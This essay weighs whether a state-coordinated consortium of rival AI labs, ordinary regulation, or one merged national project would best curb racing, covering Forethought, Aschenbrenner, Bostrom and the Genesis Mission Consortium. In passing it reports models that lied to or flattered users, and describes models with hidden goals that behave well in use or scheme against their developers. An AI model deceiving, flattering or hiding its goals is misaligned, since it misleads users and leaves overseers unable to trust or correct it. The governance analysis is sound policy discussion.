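# Whether a consortium of separate AI labs would curb racing or entrench it

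## What a consortium of rival AI labs would be

In a consortium of AI labs, rival developers stay separately owned and run but share some work or rules under the coordination of a state. It is one way for a government to gain more control over frontier labs, the few companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. In the United States, these include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government could instead regulate each company separately or merge them into one national project.

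The choice has become practical because frontier training is expensive and concentrated in a few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how security worries, especially the fear that AI could help people make cyber-weapons and biological weapons, had pushed governments towards overseeing the largest training runs. He estimated that this oversight could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, since almost nobody else could pay for the chips and electricity. He projected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and would require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A government can plausibly organise an industry with so few companies and such conspicuous data centres.

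Some proposals would centralise all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, in one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an early comparison of one project with several, said that nobody had analysed the question in enough detail given its importance. The US government has since founded a consortium for scientific research. Leading labs contribute to it, but it has no evident influence over how fast they build their own models.

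### The three arrangements

Under ordinary regulation, the labs compete as companies normally do. Each lab must follow the state's rules but has no obligations to the other labs. The rules can be mild, such as requiring a lab to tell the government about a planned training run, or severe, such as requiring it to wait for permission.

In a consortium the labs also keep their own owners, staff and products, but they share something, such as a research programme, a computing facility, a security standard or a timetable. The state coordinates what they share, and each lab decides everything else for itself.

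A merged project is a single national organisation that does all the frontier training in the country. A government could form it by combining the labs or by closing all but one. It still has foreign competitors but no domestic ones.

These arrangements are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Belfield's plan for a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies starts with a pilot project that later absorbs the remaining projects, so a consortium could be a step towards a merger. A strict regulator may also control separate labs more tightly than a loose consortium would, so the number of organisations is a poor guide to how much control the state has.

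### Racing

Racing means moving faster, or taking fewer precautions, than a developer would choose if no rival could get there first. For example, a lab might set aside three months to test a new model for dangerous behaviour, then learn that a competitor will release a similar model in five weeks. If its managers cut the testing to four weeks in response, they accept more risk solely because of the competitor.

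A race to the bottom develops when rivals match each other's cuts to testing. After one lab shortens its tests, a competitor cuts its own to two weeks, the first lab cuts again, and both may end up with a few days of testing and the same relative position as before. Both would have preferred that each lab test for three months. Neither can return to longer tests alone without giving the other a head start, so an agreement or an outside rule could leave both better off.

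Competition can also create a race to the top, in which rivals try to outdo one another in safety, or in openness about safety. For example, a hospital group might buy only from labs that let outsiders test their models, which would give other labs a reason to allow testing too. According to Forethought, competition may also lead labs to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products. The incentive to build safer products depends on customers wanting safety and being able to recognise it. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives harmful advice, but they can hardly judge how well a lab guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Competition could therefore push the same labs to strengthen the safety measures buyers can see and weaken the ones they can't. Forethought leaves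 open whether the race to the top or the race to the bottom would prevail for AGI.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could raise the stakes of racing between labs. A lab might have its current model design training experiments, write the code and analyse the results. The improved model would then do the same work faster. Suppose two labs each need twelve months of research to build the next generation of model, and one is two months ahead. Its lead is a sixth of a generation. If the new models double the speed of research at both labs, the following generation takes six months, and the same two months are a third of a generation. After another doubling, they are two thirds. This arithmetic assumes that research effort, not the supply of chips, limits progress, and that the trailing lab cannot copy the leader. Where those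 assumptions hold, a small lead becomes more valuable, and labs are more tempted to skip a safety test to gain or keep it.

Forethought thinks slowing down would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability), and racing makes it harder to pause then. Merging the domestic labs would end competition between them, but teams inside the merged project could still compete with one another, and the project could race against China. Regulation could moderate racing between labs that stay separate.

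### What a consortium may or may not control

Four powers matter when comparing the arrangements, and a consortium could hold any combination of them.

| | Rivals under ordinary regulation | Consortium | Merged project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What research the labs share | What each lab publishes or the law makes it disclose | Whatever the members agree to pool | Potentially everything, inside one organisation |
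| Who pays | Each lab and its investors | Members, the state or both | The state, private investors or both |
| Who decides when a larger model may be trained | Each lab, unless the law requires approval | Each lab, unless the consortium has a veto | The project's leaders or the government above them |
| Who gets to use the results | Each lab and its customers | Those whom the members and the state agree on | Those whom the project's leaders or the government admit |

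The effect of sharing research depends on what the labs share. Members could pool methods for detecting dangerous behaviour while losing little commercial advantage. If they pooled training techniques, the weaker labs would gain on the leader. Much research falls between these cases. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

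How a consortium is funded affects its authority over its members. Members may contribute cash, computing power, staff time or access to their models, and the state may add public money. A consortium that depends on voluntary contributions has little power over its largest contributors, because they can stop giving.

Belfield sketches a series of steps for controlling the pace of training. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later they might also have to submit a risk assessment, such as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually regulators could require advance approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. To enforce these rules, the government would let only compliant companies accumulate the vast number of advanced chips that a frontier run needs, and auditors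 would check usage reports from the largest data centres for undeclared runs. Belfield would give these powers to a regulator that oversees separate companies, so a government could refuse a training run without a consortium. A consortium could have the same power if a law granted it or every member agreed to it by contract.

Who can use the results is a separate question. A consortium could reserve them for its members, pass them to government agencies or open them to everyone, while each lab kept selling its own models. In a merged project, customers' access would depend on the project's rules. Forethought suggests that such a project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, but warns that its leaders could abandon this policy more easily than competing firms could stop looking for customers.

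Of these powers, the power over pace has the most effect on racing. Suppose two labs in a shared-research consortium each plan to train a much larger model in the spring, and one moves its run forward to February after hearing of the other's plan. The consortium cannot stop either run, and the techniques its members pooled may have made both cheaper. If the consortium could refuse training runs, both labs would have to apply for permission, and it could hold both back until each had finished its safety tests, so neither would lose its place by waiting.

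Such a veto works only if it covers every lab that could carry out the run and no member can resign and train the model anyway. Both conditions are demanding. Who votes also matters, because labs that judge one another's applications have an interest in delaying competitors. If public officials decide instead, the consortium comes close to the regulator that Belfield describes.

Much of the disagreement about consortia comes from people picturing different kinds of organization. The prediction that members will keep racing fits a research pool well, because pooling leaves each member's reasons to hurry in place. The hope that members will slow down together assumes that the consortium has some control over the pace of development, or at least that members can check whether the others are keeping a promise to slow down. Pooling research also creates more ways for know-how to leak, while joint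 control over pace brings the labs closer to being a cartel, a group of firms that restrict competition for their own benefit.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

The closest thing to such a consortium today is the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the US Department of Energy launched in February 2026. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a larger programme that President Trump founded by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of that order, describes the country as being in a race for AI dominance and compares the effort with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

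The order is about applying AI to science, although the comparison suggests a central project to build the most powerful AI. It instructs the Secretary of Energy to connect federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform, and to name at least 20 scientific and technological challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. By July 2026 the list had grown to 33, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The additions included searching decades of space data with AI agents and speeding up the design of weapons components.

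Leading labs have taken part from early on. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the signatories of memorandums of understanding. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) put consortium members' commitments at more than $800 million in computing resources, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. The members then were the department's 17 national laboratories, five nuclear-weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

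On 8 October 2026, eleven companies pledged a combined $2.4 billion. According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, the chip designer Nvidia pledged $1 billion, its competitor AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, Anthropic and Google $150 million each, and the other six companies smaller sums. The three frontier labs thus account for about a fifth of the total. xAI and Microsoft are not among the eleven, and Meta is neither among them nor among the signatories of December 2025. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that the pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, so the sums are not cash. They probably include some earlier promises, since FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* put the industry total in late November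 at $2.5 billion, less than the July and October figures combined.

According to the Department of Energy's launch statement, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium finds partners for its members, publicises funding opportunities, concludes agreements, tracks projects and holds events. TechWerx, an intermediary run by the research institute RTI International, administers the consortium. The department now lists five working groups for members, covering AI model development and validation, data standards, high-performance computing, robotics, and workforce training.

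None of these tasks includes approving, delaying or refusing a training run that a member carries out for its own products. The executive order sets rules for outside partners on cybersecurity, user vetting, access to federal data and ownership of inventions, but these rules concern work within the Mission. The order also provides for large-scale training of scientific models on the government's platform. Neither document expressly denies the consortium power over frontier training, but the functions that the department and the White House list strongly suggest that it has none. Such a power would need a procedure and some means of enforcement, and both documents lack them.

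The consortium has a modest role in the other three powers. Members share research through working groups and joint projects, but the order does not require a lab to show its competitors how it trains its commercial models. Public agencies and companies both contribute resources. Project teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government receives rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The consortium is evidence that competing labs will give computing power and model access to a common scientific effort. It cannot show whether membership would restrain a race over the models themselves, and the order's declared aim is to speed up the development and use of AI. Other initiatives, such as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, deal with rules for the labs' own conduct.

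No government appears to have announced a merger of its frontier labs. In the United States, the plans made public in late 2026 keep the companies separate. In *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, Stan (2026) relayed a November *Wall Street Journal* report that the Trump administration intended to name more than two dozen companies "national champions" to help them sell abroad against Chinese competitors. The programme would bundle American chips, models and other products for foreign buyers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are listed as separate firms. An export plan is only weak evidence of what an administration might do in an emergency, and it is no evidence of what other governments intend.

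## The case for keeping the labs separate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought analysis in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025, think that merging the American labs would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They hold this view tentatively. They call their work a rough research note, and their firmest advice is that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good.

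Davidson and Hadshar use "centralisation" to mean that a single project does all the pre-training, the large initial training run that gives a model its general abilities. Requiring labs to get permission for such runs doesn't count, so a consortium with a veto over training would still consist of separate labs. In the online discussion of their post, one critic objected that a central body deciding who may train which models has already centralised development in practice. Davidson, who appears to have written the replies, answered that one project with sole control of a very powerful technology differs importantly from several labs under common rules.

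### What a merger would change

Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to reduce domestic racing by less than it seems, because regulation could also reduce it. If competition had led labs to cut their safety testing from twelve weeks to four, a merger might restore the lost eight weeks. But if the law already required ten weeks, a merger would restore only two, and rivalry between the merged project's teams could reduce even that.

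They can't tell whether a merger would ease or worsen the race with China, or make model weights less likely to be stolen. They are more confident that the merged project would have more power than any single lab, closer ties to the government, and no competitor pressing it to sell its best models widely. They think rules could limit these effects, but have seen no plan that would reliably bind the project once it had become powerful. They conclude that the benefits of a merger probably don't justify the added risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship.

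They list seven ways in which this conclusion could be wrong:

- The government may be able to protect one project against theft but not several.
- Regulation may fail to curb racing between separate labs, since good rules are hard to write for such a new field.
- China may speed up less than the United States, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead and reduce racing.
- Someone may find reliable ways to make a merged project share its services and to prevent a coup.
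- The danger of an AI takeover, or of world-ending weapons spreading, may outweigh the danger of concentrated power. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many others' estimates.
- A very good merged project may turn out to be achievable, or the achievable versions of separate labs may be bad.
- A merger may be inevitable, which would make the comparison pointless.

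Separate labs and a merged project both depend on a competent government. A government that cannot write good rules for five labs would probably also struggle to run a single enormous project, so weak regulation is not in itself a reason to merge the labs. Davidson and Hadshar expect the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the number of labs.

Their example of a good version with several labs has a central body that must approve any training run for a significantly more capable model, which is close to a consortium with control over pace. A commenter also mentioned the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition whose members would train several AGIs at the same time, each on its own computers. The discussion also includes a compromise in which one tightly restricted project would do the pre-training and test for catastrophic risks,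 and more than five companies would adapt its models and sell them. That would end domestic racing over pre-training and preserve competition for customers, if someone could keep the project within its limits.

### Competition over safety

Merging the labs would weaken the incentives that could lead them to compete to be safer. The merged project would have no domestic competitor to outdo, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.

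The critic saw little sign of such a race. Over the previous year, labs had mostly published safety research with no direct use in their products. They were under pressure to issue some kind of responsible scaling policy, a statement of the safeguards a lab will adopt as its models become more capable, but not enough to make those policies strong. To share a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, a lab would have to give its competitors valuable intellectual property. Davidson accepted that a lab might refuse, but he thought it could still use its aligned AI to test other labs' systems, or win customers by proving that its own was safe.

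The two also disagreed about customers. The critic compared safer AI with products with environmental or social labels, which change buyers' behaviour only slightly. Davidson answered that customers benefit personally when an AI system serves them faithfully, and that they can rely on a regulator or a government testing institute to judge its safety.

In later comments, apparently from spring 2025, the critic said that several companies had since released models that blatantly lied, and that many users, the critic included, had switched to them because they were more capable. The critic expected companies to reduce the lying that users noticed, and mentioned that OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. But a model with hidden bad goals might behave well in everyday use and give customers nothing to complain about.

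Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on consumer pressure. He considered it only a small reason to favour a merger, since an ordinary government-led project would not do much better. Other conversations had also made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

This exchange draws on a few products and one user's choices, so it is weak evidence about demand in general, but it suggests that customers may put up with dishonesty even when they notice it.

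Rough probabilities help explain why someone might prefer two labs to either one or six. The critic argued that each additional AGI project is another chance to build a misaligned system, and that one such system could be catastrophic however careful the other labs were. Davidson replied that one responsible lab could also rescue the others. It might share an alignment method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power, or show that a company can develop AI safely and still make money. The critic estimated that these achievements, if they happened, would have a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk.

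The table below uses two illustrative figures from their exchange, a 5 percent risk of disaster per project and a 40 percent chance that a project solves alignment. It assumes that the projects' results are independent.

| Number of projects | Chance that at least one causes a disaster | Chance that at least one solves alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% |
| 6 | 26% | 95% |

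The second project raises the chance of a solution by 24 percentage points and the chance of a disaster by about 5. Each of the next four raises them by an average of about 8 and 4 points respectively. Whether those extra projects are worth having depends on whether one lab's success can protect people from another lab's failure. Davidson thought it could for the next few years, but might not once AI could design world-ending weapons. Labs that use similar methods would also tend to succeed or fail together, so the table probably exaggerates the effect of adding more labs.

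According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the AI industry, OpenAI and Anthropic now set the pace for everyone else. If that is right, the United States has come close to Davidson's preferred number without a merger. But the commentary also calls the contest between the two companies the most pivotal race in the industry, so having only two leaders has evidently not stopped them from racing.

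### Whether a merger is inevitable

If the labs will end up in one project anyway, governments have good reason to start designing it early. Davidson and Hadshar accept this reasoning but doubt that a merger is inevitable.

Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to the single project that some argue is inevitable. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. For example, if training costs each project $200 billion and total revenue is $500 billion, each would take in $250 billion and keep $50 billion. Competition might also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

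This calculation assumes that total revenue stays the same when a second seller enters the market. Another commenter pointed out that competition between similar models had driven prices down to roughly the cost of running them, while a single project with a big lead could charge far more. If competition reduced total revenue from $500 billion to $350 billion, each of the two projects would lose $25 billion. For both to profit, total revenue must therefore be more than double the cost of one project even after prices have fallen, which is harder to achieve.

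Recursive self-improvement could also eliminate all but one project. The first lab to automate AI research might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which Davidson tends to define as control of more than 99 percent of economic output for as long as the holder likes. He and Hadshar take this danger seriously but think that well-designed rules could make it very unlikely. Outsiders could oversee how the leading lab trains and uses its models. The government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models near the frontier. To limit its lead, the government could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. A government would have to impose these rules before the leader became strong enough to defy them, and selling weights would create more places where they could be stolen.

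The last argument is that national security will drive the government to take over. Davidson and Hadshar agree that the government will want to be heavily involved, but say it could use defence contracts or public-private partnerships. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes how this works in the arms industry. The US government controls companies such as Lockheed Martin by being their main customer, granting security clearances and placing its own employees in their plants, though it seldom owns any part of them. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also order them to put government work first. These powers make a merger less necessary for national security, although a government in a crisis might still choose one.

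### Investor-owned labs

Bostrom wants AGI development to stay in companies that people and governments around the world can invest in. The companies would follow the host government's safety rules, and the government could stop them from developing more advanced models until they met its standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. He notes that the industry already roughly fits this description, so supporters of the model should resist nationalisation as well as work for wider ownership.

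A government might break its promise once the companies became enormously valuable. Bostrom relies partly on politically influential shareholders to prevent this, because they would lose money if the government seized the company. He also suggests practical obstacles, such as keeping data centres and model weights abroad. In one version, several foreign countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries kept sending signed messages.

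Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. Americans make up about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a US government project would exclude everyone else from ownership. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal shares and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that global stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal but still extremely unequal. Ownership also differs from control. Some shares in his own example carry 1,000 votes each, and he reports that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies.

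Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one investor-owned AGI company or several. He reasons that if AGI is much like earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers. But if it could lead to a misaligned superintelligence, the leading developer may need to pause for safety work, which is harder with competitors close behind. His model would allow a government to license one company and close or absorb the others, creating a merged project in private hands. His argument therefore counts against nationalising the labs but not against merging them.

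Both wider ownership and expropriation came closer in 2026. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed in June to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Those valuations led some observers to propose that the federal government seize part of the companies' stock. The essay criticizes founders who promised to develop AI in humanity's interest for giving in to market incentives, which is a reason to doubt that more investors would make the labs more careful.

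A government's ability to seize a lab may be a safeguard. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a government-led project to become a de facto world government, because the company's own government can monitor it and take it over by force if it grows too powerful. Some of Bostrom's protections for investors, such as foreign data centres and shutdown keys, would make seizure harder, which could weaken one of the reasons for trusting private labs.

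Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a different option, a US-led project in which other governments would have a say in a few decisions. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The series claims that such a project would significantly reduce catastrophic risk compared with a US-only project, which leaves open whether it would be safer than several private labs. Forethought doesn't currently plan to take the work further.

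### The objection to a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In their Lawfare article *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that a secret, military and centralised project would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. They compare AI with nuclear power, which they say has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared radiation. Because they give two causes, the example can't show how much of the distrust came from the association with weapons.

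They also argue that the Manhattan Project had a single purpose, while AGI would be useful in almost every field. In their view, a country gains most from such a technology by spreading it through its economy, which secrecy would hinder. A militarised project could also provoke a race with China that the United States might lose, because China can build power stations and data centres quickly.

Chessen and Martell prefer a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo to simply leaving the labs to compete. By their estimate, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or $100 billion today. An Apollo-style programme for AGI would pay for safety research, energy and education, and for technical approaches that companies neglect. But Apollo was a single national programme, so their objections to a merged project concern secrecy and military control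 more than the number of labs. Those objections would be weaker against an open, civilian project than against a consortium that worked in secret for the military.

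## The case for merging them into one project

Supporters of a merger argue that a consortium would leave the labs' incentive to race in place. Its members would still own their models, earn their own revenue and answer to their own investors, so each would still gain by releasing a better model before the others did, even if they shared a safety method or a computing facility. On this view, only a single owner or a single authority that can give orders to all the labs would change that.

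Suppose one of two consortium members delays a model by four months to finish its safety tests, and customers worth $3 billion a year move to the other member. If one owner held both labs, the second lab's gain would cancel the first lab's loss, and the delay would cost the owner only the sales that neither lab made in the meantime. A consortium could imitate this by making the faster lab hand over its extra revenue. It would then need similar agreements about investment and about researchers who leave for the faster lab, and each agreement would make the members less separate.

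Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that a company that holds back can lose investors and the best researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Automated research would make holding back a greater disadvantage, because rivals would gain more ground during each month of a pause. Rodriguez concludes that someone should set rules for all the companies at once, so her account supports a merger only if such rules would fail.

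Spending commitments add to the pressure. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part comes to about $3.5 billion a month. The company would owe this even if it stopped training new models, though it could still use the chips to run existing ones. A merger would not cancel these contracts, but the new owner could pause training without losing sales to a domestic competitor.

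### Who wants one project

The best-known argument for a merger is mainly a forecast. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his influential June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, with ties to the Defense Department like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He calls the companies in it a "national consortium", but one merged lab would do the core research, so it would not be a consortium of separate labs.

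Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is about what will happen, not what should. He nevertheless gives several reasons for wanting it:

- Private companies probably cannot keep Chinese intelligence from stealing their models.
- Superintelligence would be a weapon, and the United States does not keep nuclear weapons in check by letting several companies have arsenals. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries, while the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test.
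- Competition could push every lab to race through the period when AI systems improve themselves. To spend part of an American lead on safety work, the labs would have to coordinate.
- A national project could pool Western scientists and chips, win the race against authoritarian states and then enforce limits on who else builds superintelligence.

He also thinks regulation would be too slow. He imagines decision-makers with ambiguous safety measurements who must choose whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. Years of careful standard-setting would not help them choose. He isn't confident that a government project would choose well, but he thinks leaving the decision to start-ups would be worse. He expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, so the lack of an announced merger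 in 2026 does not yet refute him.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put speed first, calling in its 2024 report for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). Such a programme need not involve a merger. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post expected a "Manhattan Project" to mean light government involvement and more money for the existing race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) instead argues for deeper government involvement on the grounds of espionage and sabotage, and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

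Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the idea cautious support around the start of March 2026. Futurism reported him saying it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that he was unsure and it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. According to Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders*, he also called a close partnership between governments and the companies extremely important. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had suggested using the Defense Production Act to impose its contract terms on the company. The journalist Casey Newton thought Altman did not want the government to nationalise the labs, at least not yet. Altman's remark is therefore weak evidence that lab leaders favour a merger.

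Calls for nationalisation became more common later in 2026, though few of them ask for a single project. In May, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna's *Who should own AI?* (2026) responds that the state should act as a referee instead. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in a Schneier on Security essay that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. In September, Italy's Five Star Movement included "state-run" AI in its programme. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the phrase confuses state ownership with national control over data and security, which private Italian or European companies could also provide.

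Reports differ on what Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, wants. Mint's *Palantir’s Karp joins Altman, Amodei, Musk in calling for AI guardrails* reports that he called for nationalised labs and for civil and criminal liability for irresponsible developers. Il Foglio reports that he accused the labs of welcoming the state to escape lawsuits and steady their finances. It also notes that his own book recommends a partnership between government and the software industry.

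In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that a few oligarchs should not hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers took this for a bailout, so three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he explained that the owners should get nothing, unlike the French companies that received large payments when France nationalised them in the 1980s. He suggests using the Defense Production Act. He wants to take the technology away from its present owners, which a government could do without merging the companies.

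### To go faster or to go slower

Some supporters of a merger, including the commission, want it to speed up development, while others want it to slow development down. Aschenbrenner wants to do both, by pooling resources to gain a lead over China and then using part of that lead for safety. For example, a project ten months ahead could stop for four months and still be six months ahead.

The plan depends on the project's leaders being willing to stop. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if a government merges the labs to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time may become politically harder, even with a larger lead. When a commenter observed that a government might merge the labs for safety instead, one of the two replied that this seemed much less likely because there was already so much talk of beating China.

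The critic who debated Davidson wanted a merger in order to slow development. Under this plan, one controlled project would inspect each new system carefully, use any aligned ones for alignment research, and build nothing further until it was confident of the result. Another commenter thought a central project could react better to early signs of scheming, where an AI system hides its real goals from its developers. The project could stop and investigate, which would be harder for a body overseeing separate labs because most of the technical talent would probably stay with the labs. A third argued that a single project is easier to stop because fewer people have to agree, but conceded that heavy regulation might make several labs as easy to stop as one.

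Schneier and Sanders also want less training. They hope that scientific cooperation will replace what they call "perpetually dueling training runs", and that the costs and benefits to the public will determine how much training is done. Their plan would split the two companies' work into research, run like the national laboratories, and computing, run like a water or electricity utility. The new agencies would aim for useful AI and stop pursuing AGI. But the plan covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google and the other private labs could continue to race. It also applies only if the two companies fail financially. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, which suggests that the markets have not rejected it, although Il Foglio reported that OpenAI had postponed its own share sale.

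A merger could speed up development even if nobody intended it to. The commenter who expected a single project to charge higher prices added that, as the only employer, it could pay researchers less. Higher prices and lower pay would both leave more money for training. Merging the labs would remove a domestic reason to hurry, but it would also give more resources to a project whose founders might want speed.

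### Whether strict rules already amount to a merger

The critic called strict rules a form of centralisation to rule out regulation as an alternative to a merger. If only a central decision-maker can stop the race, then regulation that works well is a form of centralisation and should not count as a success for separate labs. The critic also expected most attempts at such regulation to go badly.

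Davidson used the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training. The two positions are compatible, because one concerns how fast AI is developed and the other concerns who has the models. If five labs were under a regulator that could refuse any large training run, the regulator would control the pace almost as fully as the head of a merged project would. But five organisations would still have powerful models and staff who can recognise misconduct. If one lab tried to use its models to seize power, the other four would have the means to resist, whereas after a merger no other domestic organisation would.

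The critic's argument also creates a problem for supporters of a merger, because if strict rules control pace as well as a merger does, a government can get that benefit without creating a single holder of the technology. One way to do this, which Kim mentions in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, is through "golden shares" that let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. The state would then have command over the labs without common ownership.

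A supporter of merger can answer that rules always leave gaps that rivals will look for. Rodriguez gives the example of a limit on the computing power used to train a model. It slows progress only until engineers find more efficient methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did in early 2025 when it matched leading American models with a fraction of the computing power. Five competing labs would have a strong commercial reason to look for such methods. The regulator could respond by restricting the methods too, then the size of research teams, then the use of AI in research, until it was making most of the labs' important decisions. A single project would need fewer rules because its managers would gain less from evading them. This is a better argument for merger than the dispute over the word, but it depends on how many gaps a regulator would have to close, which nobody has measured.

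### Three objections

Davidson and Hadshar observe that teams inside one project could still race. Two teams might each want their design chosen for the next large training run, and each might play down a worrying test result to get it. A supporter of merger can reply that the project's director could order both to wait and could reward whichever team finds a flaw. The coordinator of a consortium does not control the members' pay, promotions or computing budgets. Internal racing should therefore be easier to control than racing between companies if the director wants to control it, though a director under orders to beat China might encourage it.

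The next objection is that a single project would be badly run. One commenter noted that many small decisions affect how fast a lab works, such as whom to hire, which research to pursue, how to fix failing training runs and how to share knowledge between teams. A poorly managed project with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-managed one. A single project would probably be worse run than the best of several competitors. Even Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy. He recalls that early in American atomic research, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000, and his colleague Leo Szilard blamed the authorities for at least a year's delay.

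One commenter claimed that nuclear fusion researchers in the 1960s learned quickly from many small projects, until supporters of ever-larger tokamaks (doughnut-shaped magnetic reactors) won most of the government funding for about half a century. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, so the difficulty of the problem may have caused the centralisation. A third estimated from Wikipedia that about half of today's fusion companies use non-tokamak designs that date from the 1960s. That somewhat supports the claim that central funding neglected alternatives, but it doesn't show that any of them would have worked sooner.

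Bad management has an advantage for people who want AI development to slow down, because it delays progress. One commenter thought a massive slowdown in capabilities would be the most important effect of centralisation. Davidson found this view reasonable but did not share it. He did not want bureaucracy that slows everything and makes a project less competent, because reducing the risks of AI requires competent people who prioritise the right work. An approval process that delays a training run by three months could also delay a security fix.

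The third objection is that a careless government might run the project. In late 2024 a commenter predicted that Donald Trump, then about to return to office, would appoint someone who didn't understand the dangers or care about them. Cooperation with allies might have put more responsible people in charge, but the commenter doubted that the United States would share control when it was so far ahead. Another participant also opposed a single project under Trump, despite citing signs that conservative lawmakers were receptive to warnings about catastrophic risk.

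Aschenbrenner would want a government project under any administration, because he considers a chief executive with sole command of superintelligence more dangerous than an elected government. His comparison omits that when a regulator sets weak standards for several labs, each lab can still be more careful than the law requires, though it may lose ground to competitors by doing so. If the head of a merged project is careless, no other domestic lab is left to be more careful.

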